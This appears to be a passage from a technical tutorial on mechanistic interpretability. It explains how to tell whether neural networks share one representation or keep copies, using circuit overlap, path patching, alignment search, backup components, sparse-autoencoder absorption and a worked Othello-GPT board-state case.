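| Share of a typical example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

These figures come from a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients at several points between the two inputs. Heads and MLPs recur from one example to the next, but removing another task's circuit does nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. Neurons are far more specific to a task, but few recur even across examples of the same task. Sparse autoencoder features in one of the models behaved much like neurons.

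An experimenter should therefore compare the overlap between distance and country questions with both the overlap for an unrelated task and the overlap between two sets of distance questions. The choice of attribution method can affect overlap more than the choice of task. Circuits that two methods found for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

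High overlap with a known circuit doesn't guarantee that a circuit works. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes a circuit from edge attribution patching that contained at least 90% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit but by itself reproduced none of the model's performance on the task.

Combining the distance, direction and country queries before looking for a circuit creates a different problem, because the resulting circuit could work for all three yet contain three separate mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that it preserves by itself. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition.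 A single circuit built from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, largely because it included parts of both mechanisms. Of its connections, 70% appeared in only one of the two separate circuits.

Testing each circuit on the other query is more informative. Rai and colleagues did this for 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. Each circuit worked on the other's variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 when both worked and 0.55 when only one did, so overlap did not distinguish these cases. The median was lower, at 0.45, when neither worked.

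As a remedy, the team groups examples by which connections matter for each one, then finds a circuit for each group. The grouping cleanly separated different tasks. Within a task, it helped with the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, but it was not consistently better than random grouping for the other pairs. It is still a useful check before averaging over all the prompts for one query, because a model might answer country questions about famous cities differently from those about small towns.

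### One head, several variables

Two queries can depend on the same head without using the same variable, because a head writes a vector with many directions. Wang and colleagues' inhibition heads are an example. The team replaced these heads' outputs with ones from prompts that changed either the position of the repeated name or the name itself. The resulting logit difference was approximately

2.31p + 0.99t,

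where p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. The value of t is 1 if the signal about the name is correct, 0 if it comes from an unrelated name and −1 if it points to the other person. The same four heads thus carry two variables, and the model uses both.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for such variables in a head's weights. Any weight matrix W can be written as

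W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each term links one input direction to one output direction and σ gives its strength. In one of GPT-2's name movers, one direction separated names from action words such as "went", and another responded mainly to the first token of the text. These patterns suggest separate functions, but the paper acknowledges that it hasn't established what each direction causes. *Talking Heads* provides causal evidence for an individual term. Removing the one that best matched later heads' weights, from a single inhibition head, generally weakened the inhibition signal by 7% to 14%.

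Path patching can make the same distinction by changing only part of the sender's output. In step 2, instead of replacing the whole clean output o with the altered output o′, the experimenter uses

o + ((o′ − o) · a)a,

where a is a direction of length 1.

Suppose a head writes two numbers in separate directions, one for location and one for the local language. It writes (3, 1) for Lyon and (7, 4) for Lisbon. Answers about distance and country depend on the first number, and answers about the local language depend on the second. Replacing the head's whole output for Lyon with its output for Lisbon changes all three answers, which could wrongly suggest that they share one variable. Changing only the location direction gives (7, 1), which changes the distance and country answers but leaves the language as French, so only distance and country share a variable. The experimenter can find the location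 direction using distance questions alone, as for a transfer matrix, and then patch it along the routes to the suspected country and language readers.

Patching a direction can also produce a false positive, as in the example of gender and verb number from *Parasite Features*. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a direction along which the two prompts' activations differ but which no later component reads. If the patched direction combines this direction with one that affects the answer, the patch can change the answer even though the model uses neither to distinguish the cities.

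The experimenter can check for this by removing the part of a that later weights ignore and repeating the edit with the rest. In a false positive of this kind, the two prompts don't differ along the remaining part, so the new edit adds nothing and the effect disappears. If the model reads the location along a, the effect should remain.

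## Telling one shared representation from copies

Path patching can show that distance and country questions both depend on a location written by one head, but not that the network holds the location only there. The network may also have copies, which are further encodings of the same variable that can act without the first. Unlike the number of lists in the tram networks, the number of copies in a trained network isn't known in advance. Separate encodings that always agree can be mistaken for one, and a backup can make an important shared encoding look unused.

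### Separate features that always agree

A network could have one location feature that only distance questions use and another that only country questions use. If both are accurate, they hold the same value for every city, and probes trained on either will agree. Distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by training, can also fail to distinguish the two features.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method to replace brute-force searches through hand-picked groups of neurons. It rotates the activations with an orthogonal matrix R, takes the first k coordinates from the source run and the rest from the base run, and rotates back:

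h_new = Rᵀ[P R h_s + (I − P) R h_b],

where P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero. Training finds R, but the experimenter still has to choose the layer, the token position and k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removed the search over k by learning a mask that gradually hardens into zeros and ones. *RAVEL* (2024), which tests how well such methods isolate one attribute of an entity, saves computation by learning only the k directions that the edit needs.

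Let u be the direction of the distance feature and v the direction of the country feature, at right angles to u. Replacing Lyon with Lisbon changes each feature by 10 units. A search trained only on distance questions should return u, but the distance answers don't rule out a direction that also includes some of v.

| Learned direction | Change in the distance feature | Change in the country feature |
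|---|---|---|
| u alone | 10 | 0 |
| Equal parts of u and v | 10 | 10 |
| 22.5° from u towards v | 12.1 | 5 |

The equal mixture fits the distance questions exactly as well as u, and also sets the country feature to its Lisbon value. A transfer matrix would then show one shared location where the network has two. Freezing the direction before testing it on country questions doesn't help, because the direction already contains part of the country feature. The third direction overshoots, so training with an objective that rewards larger effects on the distance answer will select it over the other two.

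To expose the mixture, the experimenter needs inputs on which the features disagree. When the features encode different variables, such as location and language, cities like Quebec will do. When they encode the same variable, the experimenter has to look for the network's mistakes, such as cities whose distance it gets wrong but whose country it gets right. If two prompts differ only in the distance feature, by 10, the equal mixture changes each feature by 5, so the distance feature changes too little and the country feature changes when it shouldn't.

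The experimenter can also train a direction to change one answer without the other, so that the network gives Lisbon's distance from Warsaw for Lyon but still places Lyon in France. If the network has two local features, u does this easily. If both answers depend on one stored location, no edit to that location should do it, because no place in France is 2,750 kilometres from Warsaw. The experimenter has to search for the direction before the network converts location into distance, because a later search may find the distance instead.

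### When a learned part does more than the whole

Training can also find an apparent copy at a site that the network doesn't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* illustrates this with a network of three hidden units, whose values for an input x are x, 0 and x. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second connects to it with weight 2 but is always zero, and the third connects with weight 1, so the output is x.

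With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching along the direction that mixes the first two units equally raises the first unit from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit has used the first unit's value to switch on the second, a dormant pathway that no ordinary input activates. This makes the first two units look as though they hold a second copy of the input. Replacing both units' values with their source values sets them to 5 and 0, and the output stays at 1.

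*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proved a rule that explains the mismatch. If an activation is split into parts at right angles to one another, the effects of patching each part add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole. In the small network, patching the mixed direction raises the output by 4. Patching the direction at right angles to it, which raises the first unit and lowers the second, reduces the output by 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only when patching the rest of the activation has the opposite effect on the output.

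In published results, a learned direction often has a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. In the language-model case from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a learned direction in an MLP layer scored 46.7% on a measure of the change in output, while the layer's whole activation scored −8%. On CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for finding causal features, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. Training instead to match the effect of replacing the whole input brought the learned effects at the last state before the output close to that target across fourteen models.

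A search for copies that fits a new direction at every layer and position would report copies of Lyon's location in places that contribute nothing to the answer. With cross-entropy, patching along the fitted direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state at most sites inside the networks, including sites where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues dispute that a dormant pathway explains the original case. A direction isn't suspect merely because later weights ignore part of it. Networks spread variables over many neurons, and a good direction may include some that a given later component doesn't use. The comparison with the whole state avoids this dispute because it doesn't require deciding which parts are dormant.

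Replacing the whole state at a site is also an imperfect reference, because it may have no effect when a second copy maintains the answer, even if the network uses that site. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also measure how much swapping a site adds to the effect of swapping another region of the same layer, and they keep the larger of the two figures. This check could still miss a copy in a different layer.

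### Components that take over

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured backup in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, on 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, the team measured the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. They also measured the total effect, which is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with outputs from other prompts and the later layers can respond.

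The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. It should have been at least as large, because removing a layer should also harm the later layers that depend on it. In the examples the team examined closely, removing one attention layer made a later one contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

Late MLPs also compensated, by lowering the preferred answer's logit less than usual when an attention layer that promoted the answer was missing. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, where the responses were most predictable, they accounted for 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes, and almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

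The 70% measures how much of the lost logit is recovered, not the share of facts that the model stores twice. Suppose removing a layer lowers the answer's logit by 10 points. A later attention layer then adds 3 points, and MLPs that used to subtract 6 now subtract only 2. The logit has recovered 7 of the 10 points, but only the 3 from attention could come from a second encoding of the fact. The other 4 come from the MLPs, which may be responding to the size of the signal without encoding the fact.

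To find out whether two components are copies, an experimenter removes each one separately and then both. If E is the loss in the answer's score, the interaction is

I = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B).

| How A and B are related | E(A) | E(B) | E(A and B) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds its own evidence | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Each can replace the other | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B only passes on what A wrote | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

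These numbers are idealised, and real backups are usually partial. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation was incomplete at every layer after the thirteenth. Testing every pair would take too long, since the 1,200 attention heads of GPT-2 XL form 719,400 pairs. It is quicker to remove one component, record which later components then have a larger direct effect, and test only those.

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads in GPT-2 came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B's developers trained it without dropout, so that can't be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components, which would favor networks that can work without them.

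The team measured only the logit of one answer, so their results don't show whether the later attention layer also replaces features that other components would have used. This gap matters for a study of sharing because a backup for Lyon's location might restore the distance but leave the country wrong. The experimenter should therefore disable the main encoding and ask every question again. If the answers survive, the next step is to overwrite the backup with Lisbon's location. This should change every answer if they share the backup, but only one if each has its own.

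### The same fact at two depths

A network sometimes needs a second copy of a fact because information can't return to an earlier layer. Consider the question "What is the currency of the country that Lyon is in?" The lower layers work out that Lyon is in France. If only those layers store the fact that France uses the euro, the network gets the intermediate answer "France" too late to look up the currency there. The upper layers need to store the fact as well.

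*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) studied this problem by training transformers on single facts mixed with conclusions that follow from them. The models learned to draw such conclusions only long after they had fitted the training data, a delayed improvement called grokking. They could then combine facts that had already been used in other combinations during training. When facts had appeared only on their own, the models could compare them but not chain them.

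The difference comes from where the network stores each fact. To chain two facts, the upper layers need their own copy of the second one, and training creates that copy only for facts that have served as a second step. A comparison doesn't need the extra copy because the lower layers can look up both facts in parallel, and the upper layers then compare them. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) similarly attributes the failure to deeper layers that never learned to use the intermediate answer as an input. Transformers that share parameters across layers can succeed on unseen chains, since every layer can use the same stored facts.

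An experimenter can test for duplicated facts by changing the lower-layer weights until the model outputs "peso" as France's currency. The answer to the two-step question about Lyon should also become "peso" if the fact is stored only once, but remain "euro" if the upper layers hold a copy. A probe can't distinguish these cases, because it could read "euro" from the activations in both.

The duplicated item here is a fact stored in the weights, so the duplication is weak evidence of how many times the network encodes "France". A single encoding of France in the middle layers could be the input to the second step of questions about currency, language and population, even if each of those facts also has a copy in lower layers for direct questions. If so, editing that encoding to "Japan" should change the answers to all three two-step questions.

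A variable in the activations can also have a second copy at a different depth. To look for one, the experimenter erases Lyon's location at the layer where distance questions use it, then asks which country Lyon is in. If the answer is still correct and a probe recovers the location a few layers later, the network has either kept another copy or recomputed the location from the city's name. Erasing the later encoding as well should then make the answer wrong.

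### One direction, computed afresh for each question

A prompt might read "Lyon. Distance from Warsaw: 1,400 km. Country:". The network could compute Lyon's location once, at the city's name, and use it for both the distance and the country. Or it could carry only the name forward and compute the location twice, at "Distance" and at "Country". A transformer uses the same weights at every token position, so the two separate computations may write the location along the same direction.

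If the network calculates location separately for each question but encodes it the same way, editing along a direction learned from distance questions will also change the answers to country questions, provided the experimenter edits the position where the network calculates location for the country question. A successful edit there shows that the network uses the same code for location in both cases, but not that it reads the same stored value.

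Editing different positions can show whether the network stores the location once or computes it separately for each question. If it stores the location once, overwriting it at "Lyon" should change both answers. If it computes the location separately, that edit should change neither answer, while an edit at "Distance" should change only the distance. The edit at "Lyon" is needed to distinguish the two cases, because an edit at "Distance" can leave the country unchanged in both. Even a network that stores the location once has a separate copy at each question after carrying it there.

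Comparing the values at the two positions does little to distinguish one stored value from two copies, because two separate computations that apply the same weights to the same name will usually make the same mistakes. Matching errors, which would normally be evidence of one stored value, show only that the network uses one procedure here.

### One variable, several dictionary features

Sometimes the copies exist only in the tool used to describe the network. A sparse autoencoder may split one variable over several features, and its training objective encourages this splitting.

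Let one direction f₁ stand for "in France" and another, f₂, at right angles to it, stand for "Lyon". Whenever Lyon is present, so is France, and the activation is f₁ + f₂. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction uses two features of strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is proportional to 2. But it could instead tilt the Lyon feature towards France, so that it points along f₂ + δf₁. The France feature then needs a strength of only 1 − δ when Lyon is present. If both features have output vectors of length 1, the total strength is

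(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²).

The penalty falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to about 1.41 at δ = 1, while the reconstruction stays perfect. At δ = 1, the France feature doesn't fire for Lyon but still fires for French cities without features of their own, an effect called feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when one concept always implies another, more absorption means a lower penalty, as long as the narrower concept sometimes occurs.

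Switching off the France feature has no effect on questions about Lyon but a large effect on questions about smaller French towns, which makes it look as though Lyon has its own encoding of its country. An experimenter can test this by editing the model's own direction f₁ instead of the autoencoder's feature. If the model has one encoding of "in France", removing f₁ should affect Lyon and the smaller towns alike. Absorption can also be detected from the output vectors. At full absorption, the Lyon feature has a cosine of 0.71 with f₁, whereas a feature that encoded only the city would have a cosine of 0.

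Training a second autoencoder on different text also helps to distinguish the model's structure from structure introduced by the autoencoder. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared pairs of autoencoders trained on five different text distributions and found that they shared between 26% and 59% of their features. A simpler method, principal component analysis, mostly gave no overlap and never more than 15%. The autoencoders' overlap suggests that the features reflect something in the model, but it is partial, so a split found with one autoencoder needs checking with another. The theory also predicts that large enough autoencoders will recover both the broad and the narrow concept in some hierarchies, so training a larger one may recover the missing France feature.

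### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Researchers do not yet know how often ordinary training produces copies instead of shared representations. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that it tends to produce copies. They call a representation "fractured" when a network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, each used in a different context, and "entangled" when things that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a "unified factored representation", which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent ones apart.

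Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each picture comes from a small neural network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. Because the inputs are positions in an image, researchers can also draw each neuron's output as a picture. The team took a network that had evolved to draw a skull and converted it into standard layers. They then used gradient descent, the usual training method, to train a second network with the same architecture to draw the same skull.

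The two networks produce skulls that look identical, but their internal neurons differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, whereas in the trained network the two sides don't match until the output layer. The evolved network also has separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. When the team varied one weight at a time, some weights in the evolved network opened the mouth or changed the shape of the face while keeping it a skull, but every change in the trained network distorted the image in a meaningless way.

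Both networks draw a skull, and its two halves can be treated as two queries about the same shape. One change to the evolved network alters both halves consistently, as an edit to a shared variable should. The trained network appears to draw each half separately.

The trained network could have orderly features along directions that don't line up with single neurons. Kumar and colleagues report that principal component analysis didn't reveal such features, and that moving the weights in random directions also broke the trained network's skull image but not the evolved network's. These results make it unlikely that the features are simply rotated relative to the neurons, but they don't exclude a curved or more complicated encoding.

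Later experiments suggest that gradient descent is only part of the reason representations fracture. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, gave it new starting weights and trained it by gradient descent. Partly symmetric features appeared, as they did when the team repeatedly removed near-duplicate neurons from a dense network and retrained the rest, reducing it from 5,477 weights to 343. Other methods of cutting networks to the same size did not produce these features, and the best depth varied by picture. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the gradient-trained one, but single weights did not control features such as the mouth or eyes.

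An experiment on small transformers also provides contrary evidence. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, generated sequences from five independent hidden processes and merged their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the text revealed that there were five. Tracking every combination of states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately takes 10. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction ended up using about 10, with a separate subspace for each process. This is strong evidence that gradient descent can keep independent variables separate. It is weaker evidence about fracture, because the experiment didn't test whether different kinds of question use the same subspace for a given process.

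The evidence from large language models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but always gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They conclude that it counted different objects with different procedures. But a single adding procedure would also fail if it received the wrong numbers from an earlier step, and only an intervention could distinguish these explanations. GPT-4 doesn't make the mistake, which they accept could mean either that the procedures merged or that they are still separate and better coverage hides this. They also cite the heuristics that models use for arithmetic, but these don't show how many later components read the result.

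It is easier to test whether fracture causes practical problems. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built a network by hand to compute y = |x|. It first combines the positive and negative sides into one value, so a single later weight sets the slope on both. They then took this network and others that had learned |x| by gradient descent, and retrained them only on positive inputs, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it again, for 20 cycles. The learned networks soon got the negative side wrong, while the hand-built one stayed nearly correct.

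The hand-built network's advantage had limits. It needed at least five intermediate slopes, because a sudden jump damaged its symmetry, and it forgot more than the others when the target was a saw-tooth. Evolved Picbreeder networks also forgot less than trained ones when the change suited their structure, but they all failed when the task was to paint an X on one side of the skull. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks increased forgetting in every task. This fits the idea that training uses spare capacity to build local features, even in a network that starts with a shared feature.

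Members of the same group have since tried to produce unified representations using gradient descent itself. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on division modulo 97, where the answer to x/y is the number z below 97 for which yz and x leave the same remainder when divided by 97. They also rewarded activation patterns that a second small network could compress. The best version generalised after a median of 8,000 steps instead of 98,000. Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that evidence about large models is mixed. Such models arrange days of the week and colours in regular shapes, yet GPT-5's instruction-following fell by 18.3% when other researchers altered prompts without changing their meaning. They suggest that models may have unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured representations of other topics. If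 so, a test on famous cities could find one representation even though a test on villages would find several.

### Whether synchronised copies count as one

If two encodings of Lyon's location hold the same value on every prompt tried, there is a case for calling them one representation. Knowing that there are two doesn't help someone who only wants to predict the model's answers. Causal abstraction allows a variable to correspond to any set of components, so R can correspond to both encodings together. Similarly, people usually say that a company has one customer list even if its server writes the list to two disks.

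The objection to this standard is that it would admit too much, including the three local lists in the tram example. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can match in everything an observer sees and still differ under intervention. For example, correcting a fact in one copy leaves the other unchanged. A network with separate copies also can't learn Lyon's location from one kind of question and use it to answer another kind.

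A single process keeps the two disks in agreement, which suggests counting representations by what keeps the encodings in agreement. If one computation works out Lyon's location and two heads then carry it to different places in the network, an edit before the split changes both encodings, so it is reasonable to call them one representation. If separate weights derive each encoding from the city's name, the two agree only because training happened to make both correct, and they should count as two representations.

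To distinguish these cases, the experimenter has to make the edit after the network has recognised the city's name, since replacing the name itself would change even unrelated copies. Rare cities provide a second test. Two outputs that use the same computed location should agree even when that location is wrong, whereas separately learned encodings should disagree more often as training data becomes scarce. If the same weights compute the location twice, the two results will also agree on rare cities, but they are stored separately, so editing one won't change the other.

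## Worked case: square occupancy in Othello-playing transformers

The most studied candidate for a shared variable in a trained network is the state of each board square in Othello-GPT, which can be empty or occupied by either player. The rules of Othello determine which moves depend on which squares, so an experimenter can work out in advance how editing any square should affect every move.

### The model and its sixty queries

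Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if the square is empty and an unbroken straight or diagonal line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. The discs in between then change colour. A player who has no legal move passes.

Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, with a 512-dimensional residual stream, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token names one of the 60 squares where a player can move, because the four centre squares start occupied. The network never receives a board or the rules. Since the moves are random, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability and every illegal move none. The trained model's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a second model, trained without games that open at C5, had an error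 rate of 0.02%.

Each of the 60 outputs indicates whether a particular move is currently legal, and the outputs depend on overlapping sets of squares. A disc on D4, for example, can affect 24 of the 60 moves, either as a disc to capture or as the one that closes a line. Over the whole board, there are 1,264 pairs of a move and another square that can affect it. A network with a local feature for each pair would need 1,264 features, whereas a shared board needs 128 numbers, two per square, with one for whether the square is occupied and one for whose disc is on it. This difference makes a shared board plausible but doesn't establish it, because superposition might fit the larger set into 512 dimensions.

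### One flipped disc

Suppose the game starts with black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. Black opens at C5, which captures D5. It is now white's turn, and the middle of the board looks like this.

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | | | | | |
| 4 | | | black | white | |
| 5 | | black | black | black | |
| 6 | | | | | |

White has three legal moves. Now change D5 from black to white and leave everything else alone.

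| White's move | Line that decides it | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | D4, E4 | legal | legal |
| E6 | E5, E4 | legal | legal |
| C6 | D5, E4 | legal | illegal |
| B5 | C5, D5 | illegal | legal |
| D3 | D4, D5 | illegal | legal |
| F5 | E5, D5 | illegal | legal |

C6 was legal because white could capture D5. The three new moves, B5, D3 and F5, are legal because each captures a line of black discs that ends at the white disc on D5. If the model uses one encoding of D5 for all these moves, a single edit to it should lower the score of C6, raise the scores of the three new moves, and leave the scores of C4 and E6 unchanged. If it has a separate local feature for each move, an edit found using C6 should change only the score of C6.

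An experimenter should compare logits here rather than probabilities, because the probability of a legal move can change when the number of other legal moves changes. The model should divide its probability evenly among three legal moves before the edit and five after it, so the probability of C4 should fall from 33% to 20% even though C4 is still legal.

This position is too early in the game for a real test, because a model could easily memorise the replies to four openings. The edit also takes the model outside its training data, because no legal game has two white discs and three black ones after one move.

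### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues first looked for the board state with linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. These misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% when applied to a network with random weights.

To edit a square, the team adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe's output matched the desired board. They repeated this after each layer from the fourth to the last. They ran 1,000 test cases on boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 on unreachable boards.

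Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler encoding in the same model. It records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than the disc's colour. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The model stores c × p. A linear probe for c fails because the stored value changes sign every turn, while a probe with a hidden layer can combine it with p. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

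With this encoding, an edit needs only vector addition. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", the team added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer.

Both teams scored their edits in the same way. If N moves were legal on the edited board, they took the model's N highest-scoring moves, then counted the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. The list is as long as the set of legal moves, so every illegal move on it leaves out a legal one, and a case with any mistake has at least two errors. The share of cases with a mistake is therefore at most half the average number of errors per case.

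| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it | Cases with any mistake, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 | 6% |
| Li and colleagues, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 | 3% |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's owner | 2.723 | 0.10 | 5% |
| Nanda and colleagues, removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 | 1% |

So one edit produced exactly the right set of legal moves in at least 94% of cases. The result on unreachable boards is especially informative because the model can't have memorised which moves are legal on them.

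*Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* went further and replaced the whole board at once. Baldwin trained a similar model and used the inverse of a linear probe to turn a board from another game into a 512-dimensional vector. He then overwrote the residual stream at the latest move with this vector after a single layer. The vector contained nothing from the original computation except what a probe for the board could capture. In about 28,000 tests, overwriting worked best after layers 4 and 5. In the example after layer 4, the model still clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the new board. Later layers can therefore compute most legal moves from the board encoding alone, although attention still brings in some information from the original game.

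Smaller edits can also affect the wrong square. In one of Baldwin's examples, an edit to A1 should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the directions for A1 and B2 overlap, so the edit also changed B2. The model then gave B4 a low probability, which was wrong for the intended board but matched the internal board that the probe now found.

### What an average over moves can hide

The teams report errors averaged over all moves, not the effect of each edit on each move. In Li and colleagues' cases, an edit changed the legality of about two moves on average. That is 2,120 changes over 1,000 cases, or about 35 for each of the 60 moves. If one move never responded to edits, and each failure added two errors, the average would rise by only 35 × 2/1,000 = 0.07. The reported average of 0.12 is therefore consistent with one such move, which might depend on a local feature that the edit doesn't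 change.

Some examples do show effects on single moves. Li and colleagues mapped how much the probability of the model's top move falls when they edit each square in turn. For the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. If white can capture two black discs in a line, only an edit to the nearer one matters, because turning the farther disc white still leaves a black disc to capture. If two lines each make the move legal, breaking one leaves the move legal. The model's responses matched the rules in both respects.

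Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, drew a similar map using the logit of one chosen move. The logit rose after edits that should make the move legal and fell after edits that should make it illegal. Both kinds of map fix the move and vary the square, whereas a study of fan-out needs to fix the square and record the effect on every move, over enough positions to give a result for each move.

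A more serious gap is that the researchers found their directions by training probes to predict the board, not by searching for a direction that controls one move. The direction for D5 could therefore combine separate local features that always agree, such as one used only in computing C6 and another used only in computing B5, and editing it would still change every move correctly. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to learn a direction from its effect on C6 alone and then test it on B5, D3 and F5.

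Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found a different kind of sharing. Ordinary linear probes use 192 directions, one for each of three states on 64 squares. The team instead trained a probe that gives each square s a vector r_s and each state c a vector f_c. A linear map turns the model's activation into a matrix B, and the score for state c on square s is

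r_sᵀ B f_c.

With vectors of length 52 for squares and 2 for states, the probe was right on 99% of squares. B has 104 entries, and every square uses the same two-number code for its state. To edit a square, the team changed B by r_s(f_new − f_old)ᵀ and converted the change back into an activation. Average errors were close to zero, even when they edited several squares at once. However, they tried ten strengths for each edit in every test case, which makes a low error easier to reach. The result shows that the squares share a code, but not that different moves read the same copy of a given square.

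### Many neurons that read the board

In the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda proposed that many early circuits together compute a single representation of the board and "many late circuits each use it". Neuron 1393 in layer 5 is one component that may use this representation. Its input weights match the probe directions for an empty C0, an opponent's disc on D1 and the mover's own disc on E2 (the post numbers the squares from zero). Together, these conditions make C0 a legal move along one diagonal.

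In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search for neurons that respond when a particular pattern of discs makes a particular move legal. They built on a 2024 investigation by Jennifer Lin and colleagues, which had identified such neurons in layers 4 to 6. For each neuron, Singh and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the state of each square, the latest move and the discs that move captured. Each prediction used at most four yes-or-no tests. In layer 5, trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Trees did about as well when they used the board state read by probes instead of the true board state.

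The team then tested whether these neurons affect the model's move predictions. For each playable square, they chose two lines that could make a move there legal and switched off the neurons that respond to one of them. If the neurons do what their trees describe, this should worsen the model's prediction of the move when that line makes it legal, but not when the other line does.

| Effect of switching off the neurons, for 48 squares away from the centre | Legal by the matching line | Legal by the other line |
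|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Cases where its probability fell below 1% of the original | 7.7% | 0.76% |
| Cases where its probability fell below 10% of the original | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The neurons clearly favour their own line, but in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that they have not found all the mechanisms involved.

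Different neurons thus handle different lines, even for the same move. A program with a perfect board might divide the work in the same way, although this division looks like a bag of heuristics. Across the 60 possible moves, 960 patterns can make a move legal, counting each direction and number of captured discs separately. A program could store the board once and check these patterns one by one. Many narrow rules that read the board are therefore compatible with a single shared board, and are the high fan-out we would expect from one.

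### Rules that compute the board

*MetaOthello* (2026), a framework for studying Othello variants, separates two parts of the rules. An update rule U maps a board and a move to the next board, and a validation rule V maps a board to the set of legal moves. The neurons that detect capturable lines help compute V, and other neurons help compute the board.

Singh and colleagues describe one such neuron from Lin's investigation, neuron 421 in layer 1. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the encodings of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The conditions don't include who held B4 and C4 before the move, so the rule is only a good guess, and other rules have to correct its errors.

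The model might rely on guesses because of its architecture. A person follows a game by applying U after every move, up to 60 times. The model has only eight layers, and its early layers can't use the boards that later layers computed at previous moves, so it has to work out each position largely in parallel. Empty squares are easy to identify because they are the ones nobody has played on. Nanda and colleagues found that attention in the first layer already supplies enough information to tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. Working out who owns a disc takes longer because it can change hands many times.

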